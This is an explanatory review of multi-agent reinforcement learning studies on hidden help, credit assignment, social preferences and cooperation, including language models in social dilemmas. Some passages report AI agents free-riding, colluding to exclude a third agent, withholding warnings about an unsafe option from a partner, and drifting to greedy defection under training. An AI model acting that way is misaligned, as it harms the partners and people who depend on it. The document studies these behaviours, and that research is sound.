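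These results describe equilibria, which learners may not reach. One could test whether they do by giving the agents in the Observer Model this restricted record, so that an observer remembers a player's action only if the other player cooperated. The agents would see less than before, but tit-for-tat players would no longer lose partners for retaliating.

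## A shared-key task in which help is invisible

In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent has a reason to defect when nobody will find out, because defecting raises its reward. *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Malenfant and Richards, 2026) presents a small task in which agents lack that reason. Two agents need the same key, and neither loses anything by leaving it for the other after using it. Most of the trained agents kept the key anyway or never learned to use it.

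### The task

Malenfant and Richards call this the Manitokan task, after a practice of the plains Indigenous nations of North America, who left goods at effigies for whoever came by next. Two agents move around a four-by-four grid with one key and two locked doors, one for each agent. Each agent sees only the nine squares around it. It can move forward, turn left or right, pick up the key, drop it, or open its own door. The episode ends when both doors are open or after 150 steps.

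Opening its own door earns an agent 0.5 at once. When both doors are open, each agent gets another 1.0.

| After the first agent opens its door | First agent's total | Partner's total |
|---|---|---|
| It keeps the key | 0.5 | 0 |
| It drops the key, but the partner doesn't open its door | 0.5 | 0 |
| It drops the key, and the partner opens its door | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The first agent has no further use for the key, so dropping it can't lower its reward. If the partner has probability p of opening its door d steps later, dropping the key is worth p × 0.99^d to the first agent, where 0.99 is the discount factor. For p = 0.1 and d = 40, that is about 0.07, while keeping the key is worth nothing. Dropping the key is therefore better as long as the partner has any chance of using it, unlike cooperating in the Stag Hunt, where an unreliable partner could make defection the better choice.

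Malenfant and Richards call the dropped key a "hidden gift". An agent that finds the key cannot tell whether its partner has already used it. Opening its own door earns the agent 1.5 if the partner has used the key and 0.5 if not, so the same action on the same observation can earn two different rewards.

The paper describes the task as fully cooperative and models it as a Dec-POMDP. Strictly, it is a partially observable stochastic game with separate rewards, because the agent that opens its door first gets 0.5 while its partner gets nothing. The agents' interests coincide once one door is open. Before that, each has a reason to reach the key first if it can't count on getting it later.

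### Nine algorithms that did worse than chance

The experiments included algorithms designed to assign credit between agents. *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs* (2026) describes two main approaches. One splits the team's expected reward into a value for each agent, as Sunehag and colleagues did to reduce laziness. The other separates one agent's contribution from those of the others.

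Malenfant and Richards ran ten simulations of each algorithm with different random seeds. Each simulation trained on 32 parallel copies of the task for 10,000 episodes per copy, or 320,000 in total. The agents had a recurrent network, which carries some information from one step to the next and gave them a form of memory that the agents in Gathering lacked.

| Algorithm | Approach | Result |
|---|---|---|
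| VDN, QMIX, QTRAN | split the team's value between agents | stopped dropping the key, and earned little even from their own doors |
| MAVEN | adds more persistent exploration | same |
| COMA | compares each action with the agent's alternatives | dropped the key occasionally, but learning became unstable and collapsed |
| MAPPO | PPO with a shared estimate of future reward | opened their own doors and almost never dropped the key |
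| SAF | PPO with learned communication | same |
| IPPO | PPO with independent learners | opened their own doors, with one agent dropping the key more as the other dropped it less |
| PG | plain policy gradient, with separate estimates of future reward | dropped the key occasionally |

All nine ended up opening both doors less often than agents that moved at random, which do so in only a few per cent of episodes. *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Malenfant and Richards, 2025), the preprint of the same work, gives the ideal as one key drop per episode between the two agents, or half a drop each if they take turns going first.

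Only the MAPPO and SAF agents look selfish, because they took the key, used it and kept it. The VDN, QMIX, QTRAN and MAVEN agents learned either to hold the key or to avoid it, and mostly failed to collect even the reward for their own doors. An agent that holds the key without using it deprives its partner but gains nothing itself, so its behaviour fits no definition of self-interest well.

### Showing agents their own last action

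The agents may have failed because they could not tell when to drop the key. Malenfant and Richards therefore gave each agent two more inputs, showing whether its door was open and whether it was holding the key. With these inputs, COMA, MAPPO, QMIX and the plain policy-gradient agents still did worse than random agents at opening both doors.

When each agent could also see the last action it had taken, the plain policy-gradient agents opened both doors far more often than random agents, in tens of per cent of episodes instead of a few. COMA, MAPPO and QMIX failed as before. The rewards and the agents' view of each other had not changed, so a little information about an agent's own behaviour was enough to produce much more cooperation, but only with one of the four algorithms.

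It's surprising that this worked when showing the key status did not. An agent with memory could already have inferred that it had dropped the key, because its key status changes from "holding" to "not holding" only when it does so. Apparently the network didn't learn to extract and retain that information.

Agents that saw their last two or four actions did worse than agents that saw only the last one, while those that saw eight or sixteen did about as well as those that saw one. When the experimenters shuffled the order of the eight actions, success fell almost to zero, so the order clearly matters. But if an agent only needed to remember the drop, seeing two or four actions should have worked at least as well as seeing one.

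### Why a drop earns so little credit

Suppose an agent has the key and is standing in front of its door.

1. It opens the door and gets 0.5 immediately. Training makes the preceding actions more likely, including holding on to the key.
2. It drops the key. Its reward doesn't change, so nothing marks this as a useful action.
3. The partner must find the key, pick it up, reach its own door and open it. By the time the bonus arrives, the first agent may have taken dozens of other actions, and the learning rule has to separate the drop from all of them.
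4. Early in training, the partner seldom does all this, and a drop then earns exactly as much as keeping the key. If both doors open in 3 per cent of episodes, more than a third of batches of 32 episodes contain no successful example at all.
5. After the drop, the agent may see the same picture as an agent that never found the key. If its network has kept no trace of the drop, it will expect the same future reward in both situations, even though the bonus is much more likely in one of them.

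The two rewards also require opposite behaviour, since an agent has to find and hold the key to get the first but let go of it and stay away to get the second. An agent that drops the key before opening its door loses its chance at the 0.5 until it gets the key back, so it can learn from early experience that dropping the key is a mistake. This is almost the reverse of the lazy-agent problem, in which an agent gets credit for work it didn't do.

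The partner's learning adds a further difficulty. Malenfant (2026), in *Reinforcing the World's Edge*, describes it by folding the partner's policy into the environment. In episode e, the reward that agent 1 can expect for action a₁ in state s is

Rₑ(s, a₁) = Σ R₁(s, a₁, a₂) πₑ(a₂ | s)

where the sum runs over the partner's actions a₂, and πₑ is the partner's policy in that episode. The rules of the game, R₁, stay the same, but Rₑ changes whenever the partner learns. In the key task, a drop that was worthless in episode 100 may be valuable in episode 5,000, and an agent that has stopped dropping the key by then won't find out.

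Malenfant also gives a bound that suggests why rare success is fragile. If a fraction p₀ of episodes succeed, a small change ε in the overall distribution of episodes can reduce how often a pattern of behaviour appears among the successful ones by up to ε/p₀. At a success rate of 3 per cent, a shift of one percentage point could remove a pattern from as many as a third of the successes. Even a small change in the partner could make a pattern such as "use the key, then drop it" an unreliable guide.

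It is less clear that remembering the drop helps in the way Malenfant and Richards suggest. They reason that an agent that remembers dropping the key can connect the drop with the later bonus. But the training program records every action whether or not the agent's network can see it, so training can make drops more likely even if the agent can't remember them. Seeing its last action may also help an agent behave better straight after the drop, for example by walking away instead of picking the key up again. One could separate the two explanations by showing the last action only to the part of the program that estimates future reward, or only to the part that chooses actions.

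### The correction term

Even with the last action as an input, the plain policy-gradient agents were unreliable, and their success varied a great deal. Malenfant and Richards therefore modified the learning rule. They split an agent's expected reward into a part for its own door and a collective part, J_c. The collective part depends on a partner whose policy keeps changing, so they added a term meant to account for that change. For agent i with partner j, the new rule is

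∇ᵢJ(Θⁱ) = E[ Q(oⁱ, aⁱ) ∇ᵢ log πⁱ(aⁱ | oⁱ) + ∇ᵢ∇ⱼJ_c(Θʲ) Ψ ]

Ψ = 1 / E[ log πⁱ_c(aⁱ | oⁱ) ]

Θⁱ is the weights of agent i's network, and ∇ᵢ measures how a quantity changes as those weights change. The first term is the ordinary policy gradient, which makes an action more likely the more reward, Q, the agent expects after it. In the second term, which concerns the partner's learning, ∇ⱼJ_c(Θʲ) is the direction in which the partner would change its weights to get more of the collective reward, and the extra ∇ᵢ measures how agent i's weights affect that direction. Ψ scales this term using π_c, the part of agent i's policy that leads to the collective reward. The magnitude of Ψ grows as the agent's choice at the final step becomes more certain.

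Agent i would need access to its partner's network to calculate this. Malenfant and Richards also tested a simpler version, which they call self-correction, that replaces the partner's weights with the agent's own:

∇ᵢ∇ᵢJ_c(Θⁱ) Ψ

They justify this by pointing out that the two agents share the collective reward and have the same optimal policy. The agent needs to know which part of its reward is collective, but it doesn't need any information about its partner.

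"Correction" is a slightly misleading name because the first term alone gives the direction that increases the agent's expected reward if the partner's policy is fixed. The added term depends on an assumption about how the partner will learn, and the support for including it comes mostly from the experiments.

In those experiments, policy-gradient agents with access to their last action trained for 26,000 episodes per copy of the task. They reached fairly high success rates with or without the correction. The main difference was that the standard agents' success varied widely, with sharp spikes. Rewarding agents for keeping their choices varied, a common way to stabilise learning, reduced this variance only in the early episodes. The full correction reduced it somewhat, and self-correction reduced it most. When only one of the two agents used self-correction, the variance still fell, but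 the agents succeeded later and less often than when both used it.

The experimenters also compared self-correction with LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), an earlier method in which an agent accounts for its partner's next learning step. Two versions of LOLA reached similar success rates by the end of training but were less stable, and their median success across training was lower than that of the standard agents. Neither method is better in every setting, because LOLA needs the partner's policy and self-correction needs the reward split into two parts.

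Reversing the sign of the self-correction term made agents compete for the key and avoid dropping it. Their individual rewards rose while their collective success fell. The experimenters had made the learning rule work against the collective reward, without changing the rewards or the agents' view. An observer could easily mistake these agents for selfish ones.

### What the reward for one's own door contributes

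Agents don't gain by keeping the key, so the payoffs suggest that they keep it because they have failed to learn. But the 0.5 reward for an agent's own door could still be indirectly responsible, by teaching agents to seize the key and hold it. Malenfant and Richards tested each reward separately, using policy-gradient agents that saw their last action.

With only the individual reward, the agents never opened both doors, and whichever agent reached the key first got the reward. This is expected, because dropping the key earns an agent nothing in this setting. With only the collective reward, the agents sometimes succeeded, but much less often than with both rewards.

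The second result is the best evidence for the failed-learning explanation. These agents received identical rewards, so neither could gain at the other's expense, yet they still mostly failed. The result also shows that the individual reward helps on balance. If its main effect were to make agents selfish, removing it should have improved cooperation. The individual reward probably helps because it teaches agents how to use the key, which they must know before a dropped key can be useful.

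The individual reward may still do some harm. In the main experiments, the same agent always moved first. When the experimenters picked the first mover at random in each episode, that agent collected more reward and collective success almost disappeared. When the agents took turns moving first, their contributions to collective success oscillated, with one gaining as the other lost, and success fell sharply. Malenfant and Richards suggest that the agents became uncertain about which of them would reach the key first. Competition for the individual reward of 0.5 could add to this uncertainty, since an agent that expects its partner to keep the key has an incentive to reach it first. But that incentive gives the agent no reason to keep the key afterwards.

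A cleaner test would give each agent a reward of 0.5 whenever either door opened. The agents would still learn what the key is for, but would no longer have anything to compete over.

Other changes to the rewards show that delayed credit is only part of the problem. In one experiment, agents received an extra 1.0 the first time they dropped the key after opening their doors, so the useful action was rewarded immediately, whatever the partner did. Collective success rose faster, but the agents still struggled, perhaps because the partner had difficulty finding and using the key.

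In another experiment, agents lost reward for every step they held the key after opening their doors, and they learned to avoid the key altogether. This was a sensible response to a badly chosen penalty. The penalty was at least 0.5 per step, so a single step of delay cancelled the reward for opening the door.

Some of the failures may have little to do with hidden help. In a version with one agent, one key and one door, PPO and the plain policy gradient learned the task, but a deep Q-network never got above 50 per cent success even after extensive tuning. VDN, QMIX and QTRAN also build on Q-learning, so they may have failed partly because finding a key and carrying it to a door was already too hard for them. That difficulty doesn't explain MAPPO's failure, because its agents opened their own doors. Malenfant and Richards don't settle the cause, but suggest that PPO, which limits how far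 a policy can change in one update, may perform badly when rewards shift as the partner learns. PPO agents also stayed in the tragedy phase of the commons game, whereas deep Q-networks got out of it.

The experiments never let agents see the whole grid or told an agent that its partner had dropped the key. They show that information about an agent's own actions can help, but not how much of the failure comes from the gift being hidden. Either change would take little compute to test on a four-by-four grid. I suspect a full view would help the partner find the key more than it would help the first agent learn to drop it.

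### When hidden help has a cost

The interpretation is less clear in a related experiment with different rewards. In *Emergent Reciprocity Through Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Nguyen, Malenfant and Richards (2025) placed four MAPPO agents in a 30-by-30 grid with a different type of berry in each quarter. At the end of an episode, each agent received a reward that grew exponentially with the number of types it had collected, minus a small penalty for every step. Agents could leave spare berries at trees in the centre for others to find.

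Over 7,000 episodes, the agents came to hold berries for longer and almost stopped dropping them. Nguyen and colleagues describe this as selfish resource collection. A second berry of the same type adds nothing to an agent's reward, but giving it away is more harmful to the agent than dropping the used key, because carrying the berry to the centre takes steps, which reduce reward. With no collective reward, the agent benefits only if others leave berries in return. The agents also mostly stayed in their own quarter, so they missed berries they could have collected without anyone's help. Their hoarding could reflect an incentive to maximise their own reward, poor exploration or both.

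Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, sets explicit payoffs for hidden help. Two language models each face a choice in which one option is unsafe in a way that only the other model can discover. A model can either answer a question of its own for 0.35 or give up 0.10 to discover the danger and warn its partner. If both help, each gets 0.55, and if neither does, each gets 0.35. A model that helps alone loses 0.10, while its partner gets 0.50. Helping is therefore the better choice only if the partner helps more than 90 per cent of the time, whereas in the shared-key task any chance above zero of the partner helping was enough.

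In a further test, Malenfant made the partner always help and varied both the penalty k for helping and the share α of the team's reward that went to the model being tested. Helping then raised the model's own payoff only when α was above 0.35 + k. The prompt stated the payoffs, and GPT-5.6 Sol followed them closely, never helping in 405 decisions just below the threshold and always helping just above it. Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 also understood the payoffs, but when helping lowered their own payoff, Opus 4.8 still helped in 46.3 per cent of cases and Fable 5 in 97.9 per cent.

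GPT-5.6 Sol's refusals follow from an own-reward incentive, since they stop as soon as helping increases its own reward. In the shared-key task, dropping the key takes nothing from an agent's own reward, so any share of the collective reward makes dropping it worthwhile. The agents that kept the key therefore already had the incentive to help that GPT-5.6 Sol lacked when it refused.

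## Agents that cannot see each other's rewards

In the shared-key task, an agent couldn't see whether its partner had helped. In most games with several agents, an agent also can't see how much reward the others receive. Many methods for making agents care about one another get around this by giving each agent the others' rewards. Demir and colleagues point out that researchers often do this even in games where agents see only part of the map. Outside a simulation, these reward figures rarely exist. For example, different car manufacturers have no reason to make their cars report their objectives to each other.

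### Seeing a need without a stake in it

If hidden rewards explain selfish-looking behaviour, agents should act differently once they can see each other's rewards. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, tested something close to this with two agents, only one of which could get food. Each agent had an energy level that fell over time. The agent with the food could eat it to restore its own energy or pass it to restore its partner's. It was rewarded for keeping its own energy near a target.

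The experimenters separately varied whether an agent could see its partner's energy level and whether that level counted, at half weight, towards the agent's own reward. An agent that could see the level but was not rewarded for it almost never passed food. An agent that was rewarded for the level but could not see it passed food often, whether or not its partner needed it. When the agent could see the level and was rewarded for it, it passed food mainly when its partner was low.

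In a harder version, the agent had to carry food along a row of five squares and infer its partner's energy from an outward signal. Pairs survived for about 350 steps when the agent had only the information, about 2,150 when it had only the stake, and over 2,600 when it had both.

Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, found a similar result in an agent that plans its actions by predicting its own internal state. Access to the partner's state made no difference unless the partner's distress also affected the agent's own state, and helping stopped when Sanyal replaced the partner's state with shuffled values. Even when the partner's distress affected the agent, it did not always save its partner if energy ran down faster.

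In both experiments, the stake produced the help and the information mostly improved its timing. An ordinary independent learner has no such stake.

### Estimating another agent's reward

In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose gave agents a stake in the others' outcomes while withholding the others' rewards. During training, each agent i receives every other agent's observations and actions, but only its own reward. It learns a model fᵢ that predicts this reward from an observation o, an action a and the next observation o′. It then applies the model to what happened to another agent j:

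r̂ᵢⱼ = fᵢ(oⱼ, aⱼ, o′ⱼ)

An agent that has earned 10 by reaching an open door will predict a reward of 10 when another agent reaches it. This prediction is right only if the event gives both agents the same reward. It also depends on the agent's experience, because an agent that only cleans a river stops getting examples of the reward for an apple. Each agent therefore keeps up to 2,048 of its own past steps that brought it a reward or penalty, and continues to learn from them.

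The agents keep running totals of these estimates and use them in place of the true rewards in a social preference. One such preference is benevolence, which adds a multiple of the others' average outcome. Another is the inequity aversion that Hughes and colleagues used. The running totals can also include a "look-ahead", the future reward that agent i would expect if it were in agent j's position.

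The estimates can enter training in two places. PPO has a critic, which predicts future reward. Training makes an action more likely if it turns out better than the critic predicted, and less likely if it turns out worse. This difference, called the advantage, sets the weight on the policy update.

- *Self-Referenced Reward* adds the social preference to the agent's reward, so both the critic and the policy learn from it.
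- *Self-Referenced Advantage* leaves the reward alone and changes the weight on the policy update. For benevolence, the new weight is Ψᵢ = qᵢᵢ + α × (average of qᵢⱼ over the other agents). Here qᵢᵢ is agent i's own advantage, and qᵢⱼ measures how much better things went for j than i's critic predicted.

If an agent cleans the river and the others then do better than predicted, the second method makes cleaning more likely, even though the cleaner earned nothing. The others will often do well for unrelated reasons, but over many steps these cases should cancel out. The method works less well in large groups because the average dilutes the effect of any one action. In the Escape Room game described below, benevolent agents trained this way reached at least two thirds of the best possible total with up to ten agents, but none of it with twelve.

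In the experiment, agents cannot see each other's rewards, but during training each agent can learn from what all the others observed and did. Each trained policy acts only on its own observation.

### Selfish-looking behaviour in full view

Mohamed and colleagues used three games. In their main experiments, every agent's observation covered the entire current state.

*Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) introduced the Escape Room game. In the version used here, each of five agents chooses at every step to stay put, pull a lever or stand at a door. An agent that pulls the lever gets a reward of −1. If at least three agents pull it in the same step, the door opens and every agent at the door gets 10. The highest possible total reward is 2 × 10 − 3 = 17, when three agents pull the lever and two stand at the door. However, pulling the lever never benefits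 the agent that pulls it.

In Clean Up, the river-cleaning game from the reward-exchange experiments, each apple gives a reward of 1. No apples grow when waste is above a certain level. Under Hughes and colleagues' original rules, each episode begins just past that level, so no agent can eat until one cleans the river. The river is away from the apple field, so an agent that goes there gives up time in the field. Mohamed and colleagues used five agents and episodes of 1,000 steps.

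Commons Harvest again has seven agents. Firing the beam costs an agent 1, and being hit by it costs 50.

For each method, the experimenters chose settings using three random seeds, then trained new agents on eight other seeds. The table shows the average results for settings chosen to give a high total. "Poorest" is the average reward of the agent that earned the least.

| Learner | Escape Room total | Clean Up total | Clean Up poorest | Harvest total | Harvest poorest |
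|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary independent PPO | −0.3 | 248 | 5 | 211 | 28 |
| Benevolence, true rewards | 17.0 | 1,530 | 0 | 657 | 0.6 |
| Benevolence, estimates in the update weight | 15.7 | 1,286 | 83 | 416 | 8.5 |
| Inequity aversion, true rewards | 17.0 | 964 | 96 | −1,935 | −771 |
| Inequity aversion, estimates and look-ahead in the reward | 17.0 | 1,353 | 252 | 271 | 0.3 |

The first row shows that agents can look selfish even without partial observation. Ordinary learners saw the whole state, but they didn't learn to pull the lever and rarely cleaned the river. In Commons Harvest, they ate their apples at step 46 of 1,000 on average.

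In Escape Room, the payoffs alone give even a benevolent agent reason to hesitate. If two others are already pulling the lever and two are at the door, the agent loses 1 by pulling too but raises the average reward of the other four by 20/4 = 5, so pulling is worthwhile if the agent gives that average a weight above 0.2. If fewer than two others pull, the agent loses 1 and no one gains.

In Commons Harvest, ordinary learners depleted the apples partly because of how they learned. As a control, the experimenters gave other agents a "social" reward term that counted only their own outcome. This rescaled their reward without giving them any concern for others, so their incentives were essentially the same as the ordinary learners'. Yet they collected 302 apples instead of 211, and ate them at step 108 on average instead of 46.

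This control also makes the benevolent agents' result in that game less impressive. With estimates in the update weight, they collected 416 apples, almost twice as many as ordinary learners. But the 95 per cent interval around that figure overlaps with the one around the control's 302, so it is less certain how much of the gain came from concern for others.

In Escape Room and Clean Up, estimated rewards worked about as well as true ones. Under inequity aversion in Clean Up, agents using estimates did better, but this result is harder to interpret because the agents with true rewards had no look-ahead. Without look-ahead, an agent that has just eaten seems far ahead of one that is cleaning, even though the cleaner will soon have apples too. A strong penalty for being ahead can then stop agents from eating at all. Adding look-ahead roughly doubled the total for agents using estimates, so it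 may explain their advantage.

The look-ahead also helped agents get started in Escape Room. Agents that never reach an open door have no example of its reward to learn from, so they don't predict that pulling the lever will benefit others. Without the look-ahead, they stayed at zero even when their reward included benevolence.

Aversion to being behind encourages agents to fire at each other, which produced the large negative numbers in Commons Harvest. The results varied enormously between runs, so −1,935 is a poor estimate of a typical group's result.

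### Who does the work

Group totals don't show how agents divide the work and the reward. The most productive Clean Up group in the table collected 1,530 apples, but its poorest agent got nothing throughout training. The two poorest agents did 96 per cent of the cleaning, while the richest agent ate a third of the apples and cleaned almost nothing. Another group, trained with a different preference, collected 1,710 apples, and one of its agents also got nothing.

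Mohamed and colleagues therefore also report Nash welfare, a geometric mean of the agents' average rewards. In Clean Up and Commons Harvest they calculate it as

exp( (1/N) Σᵢ log(1 + Rᵢ) ) − 1

where Rᵢ is agent i's average reward per episode, with negative values counted as 0. If five agents earn 300 each, Nash welfare is 300. If four earn 375 and the fifth earns nothing, the total is the same but Nash welfare is about 114. The group that collected 1,530 apples scored 70. The group with inequity aversion and estimated rewards scored 270, because each agent ate about a fifth of the apples and did about a fifth of the cleaning.

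Nash welfare can be misleading too. In Commons Harvest, the control that counted only an agent's own outcome had the highest score, 42, and ordinary learners scored 30. Ordinary learners soon stripped the map, so they collected few apples, though they shared them fairly evenly. Benevolent agents with true rewards collected three times as many apples but scored only 5.6, because one agent took about 560 of the 657.

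Escape Room has this inequality built in. In the successful groups, the same three agents lost 1 and the same two gained 10 in every episode. An observer might call the first three generous and the other two selfish, although all five learned from the same kind of objective.

To make agents share the burden, the experimenters had each one record everyone's estimated rewards in past episodes, and reduced the reward of agents that had earned more than the others. With this inequity aversion, the five agents earned 13.1 in total instead of 17, but even the worst-off gained 1.3 per episode.

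The agents lost reward through poor coordination, because they had no way to agree on whose turn it was to pull the lever. Each agent pulled it on the first step with probability 0.35. If they chose independently, exactly three would pull with probability 10 × 0.35³ × 0.65², or about 0.18, which matches what the experimenters observed. In a related test, giving agents a shared ledger of everyone's true rewards made almost no difference.

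The estimates were useful even when they were wrong. In another Clean Up experiment, two of the five agents earned 2 per apple instead of 1, and the others could not know this. When benevolent agents used estimated rewards, the poorest agent in the group earned 101, compared with 1 when they used true rewards.

Language models can also come to rely on others' cleaning. In *OpenSocialJax* (2026), models play an open-ended version of Clean Up in which they see only their own apple rewards. GPT-6-Sol, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and two other models cleaned less in later trials and earned less as a result. After a successful trial, some agents explicitly decided to leave the cleaning to others. The paper suggests they may have overlooked how much of their reward depended on the team's cleaning. That can't be the whole explanation, since Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 31B kept cleaning with the same limited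 information.

### Narrowing the view to 15 by 15 squares

Mohamed and colleagues then limited each agent's view in Clean Up and Commons Harvest to a 15-by-15 window around it. During training, agents still received each other's observations, which were now limited to windows of the same size. The researchers trained some agents without memory, as in the full-view experiments, and others with a recurrent network.

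They also chose new settings for every method, this time on two seeds, and trained for 7 million steps instead of 5 million. The final results again come from eight new seeds. Because of these changes, a difference between the two views could partly reflect the settings or the extra training. The totals for Clean Up were:

| Learner | Full view | Small window, no memory | Small window, memory |
|---|---|---|---|
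| Benevolence, true rewards | 1,530 | about 1,900 | 2,196 |
| Benevolence, estimates in the update weight | 1,286 | about 1,280 | 1,725 |
| Inequity aversion, estimates and look-ahead in the reward | 1,353 | 0 | about 400 |

Benevolent agents cooperated at least as well with the small window as with the full view, including in Commons Harvest, where those using estimates in the update weight collected 646 apples without memory and 482 with it. Ordinary learners collected 187 apples in that game with the small window and 211 with the full view. They depleted the apples in both cases, which suggests that the size of the view mattered little.

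Ordinary learners with memory and the small window collected only three apples in Clean Up, probably more because of tuning than selfishness. The experimenters cite this result as an example of the risk of choosing settings on just two seeds.

#### Why inequity aversion collapsed

Inequity aversion collapsed because of a problem with the look-ahead, so the collapse doesn't show that a partial view destroys cooperation in general. The reward estimates remained accurate, with correlations of 0.98 to 0.99 with the true rewards. The look-ahead uses an agent's own critic to value another agent's position from the other agent's window. In full view, both agents' observations contain the whole map. With small windows, the other agent's observation may show a part of the map that the critic has not learned to value from that position, so an agent averse to being ahead can react to a lead it doesn't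 have.

Two further tests in Clean Up, with agents that had no memory, support this explanation. Removing the look-ahead raised the total from 0 to 111. Agents that had everyone's true rewards reached 573 without the look-ahead, at the settings chosen for them, but 0 when it was added. The rise to 111 is small, but the experimenters kept the preference weights they had chosen for the look-ahead, so better settings might have raised the total further.

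The same kind of error does less harm in the update weight, where it adds noise to the credit for an action but does not penalise the agent for being ahead. Estimated rewards still worked less well than true ones in some settings. When the experimenters doubled the training time for agents with memory in Commons Harvest, benevolent agents with true rewards kept improving, while those with estimated rewards barely changed.

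### When agents do not know who shares their reward

The agents in these experiments always had the same social preference. *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences* (Baker, 2020) instead varied how much agents cared about one another from episode to episode, and made them uncertain about these preferences.

At the start of each training episode, Baker divided the agents into random groups and had the members of each group share random fractions of their rewards. Each agent received a reading of these fractions with its own level of noise, and was told that level. In the tests, every agent kept all of its own reward and knew this for certain.

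In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, each player received 2 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, 4 for defecting against a cooperator and −2 for cooperating with a defector. Each training episode had a 10 per cent chance of ending after every round. Ordinary learners ended up always defecting, although they had memory and could see both players' last actions. Agents trained with uncertain preferences learned to cooperate with one another, and they defected much more often against a partner that always defected than against one that always cooperated.

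As in the partner-selection experiments, this cooperation doesn't require any concern for the partner. If the partner stops cooperating after a single defection, an agent in the training game gets a discounted return of 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20 by always cooperating and 4 by defecting from the start.

Baker attributes the reciprocity to agents not knowing whether a partner is friend or foe, so they have to judge by what the partner does. The partner's behaviour is informative only if the partner knows something the agent does not. When Baker gave both agents identical noisy readings, both ended up defecting. When the agents got separate readings with the same noise level, they cooperated but were easier to exploit. Cooperation therefore depended on the agents having different information, not just poor information. Baker also found that reciprocity emerged much more stably when agents sometimes played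 against earlier versions of themselves.

In a three-agent game, two agents played each round while the third watched. Agents trained with uncertainty about each other's preferences learned to treat a new partner according to how it had treated others. Agents trained with known preferences never learned to do this, even though they saw the same actions.

Cooperation between two agents can come at the expense of a third. A survival game called Oasis had enough food for only two of its three agents. Ordinary learners each died about equally often. When the agents were trained with uncertain preferences, average reward rose and total deaths fell, but one agent suffered up to 90 per cent of the deaths in an episode because the other two teamed up and mostly kept it away from the food.

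Baker also tested the method in Cleanup and Harvest, where it produced much higher total rewards than ordinary training. However, uncertainty was unimportant in these games, since training with random reward sharing was enough even when every agent knew exactly how rewards were shared.

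## Language models trained on their own payoff

Most of the agents described so far began training with mostly random behaviour, so those that ended up taking from one another may never have found a better strategy. Language models, by contrast, have learned from a great deal of human writing and been trained to be helpful, so many of them already cooperate to some extent when they first meet a social dilemma. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, tested whether this cooperation survives reinforcement learning on a model's own reward, and found that it did not, even in games where the players had no private information.

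### Two open games and one with private hands

Piche and colleagues used three games for two players, each lasting ten rounds. After every round, both players learn what the other did.

The simplest game is a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used earlier, except that a player that defects against a cooperator gets 5 instead of 4. Language models' training data probably includes discussions of this game, so the prompt leaves out its name and calls the moves A and B.

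In Split No-Comm, the players divide 10 hats, 10 books and 10 balls without exchanging messages. A hat may be worth 10 to one player and only 1 to the other, and both players see all the values. Each player states how many of each item it wants to keep. If the two requests for an item add up to more than 10, the players split it in proportion to their requests. For example, a player that asks for all 10 hats when its partner asks for 5 gets 6.7.

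Trust-and-Split has only one kind of item, ten coins, but adds private information. Each player gets a hand of rock, paper or scissors that the other cannot see, and the two hands always differ. Each coin is worth 10 to the player whose hand beats the other's, and 1 to the other player. Each player sends one message, which need not be true, and then both make their requests under the same rule as before. Both players see both hands before the next round, so each can tell whether the other lied.

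If both players ask for all ten coins, they get five each, worth 50 to the player with the winning hand and 5 to the other. Each player has the winning hand half the time, so each averages 27.5. If the player with the losing hand asks for nothing, the other gets all ten coins, worth 100, and each player averages 50.

The same arithmetic gives the average reward for other pairings. A cooperator here leaves each item to whoever values it more and splits it evenly when both value it equally, while a defector always asks for everything.

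| Agent's average reward per round | Prisoner's Dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 127.5 | 50 |
| Agent defects on a cooperator | 5 | 141.7 | 52.5 |
| Agent cooperates with a defector | 0 | 68.3 | 25 |
| Both defect | 1 | 82.5 | 27.5 |

Each column is a Prisoner's Dilemma, but the incentive to defect is much weaker in Trust-and-Split, where defecting raises an agent's payoff by 2.5 per round and lowers its partner's by 25. Repetition also gives a self-interested player a reason to cooperate. In the first game, a player whose partner copies its last move earns 30 over ten rounds by always cooperating and only 14 by always defecting.

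### Training on individual rewards

Piche and colleagues trained small open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families with multi-agent GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). This method runs several games from the same starting conditions, including the same hands or item values, and compares the reward a player collects from a given round onwards with the average in the other games. If a player gets 40 in one game and an average of 25 in the others, its advantage is 15, and training makes its actions in that game more likely. Each model played against itself, and each player learned only from its own reward.

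Every model family ended at the greedy payoff in all three games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, all the models started above that payoff and drifted down to it. In the two splitting games, the Qwen models briefly earned more than the greedy payoff before falling to it, while the Llama and Gemma models started with low rewards and moved directly to greedy play. The trained models asked for as much as possible of every item, including items they valued less than their partner did.

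Greedy behaviour arose even without hidden information. Players in the Prisoner's Dilemma can see the payoffs and past moves, and both players in Split No-Comm can see all the values. The models had also encountered cooperation, at least in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where they cooperated to some extent at first and then stopped.

Even so, the greedy models did poorly on the payoff they were trained to maximise. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they earned 1 per round when they could have earned 3. If a model often cooperates and rarely retaliates, its partner earns more by defecting. In self-play the partner is the same model, so once it learns to defect, it soon faces defection too. Individual reward therefore pushes training towards defection, but both players would have earned more if they had learned to retaliate.

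The Split No-Comm prompt instructs each model to maximise its own total points, so a model that asks for everything is partly following instructions. This makes it harder to draw conclusions about the models' dispositions. But the instruction alone cannot explain the change during training, because the models received it from the start.

### Summing the rewards while the hands stay private

Piche and colleagues also trained Qwen models to play Trust-and-Split with both players receiving the sum of the two rewards. The hands were still private and the messages still unrestricted. These players earned 49.9 each per round, almost the maximum of 50, while players trained on their own rewards earned 27.5, exactly what two players get when both ask for everything.

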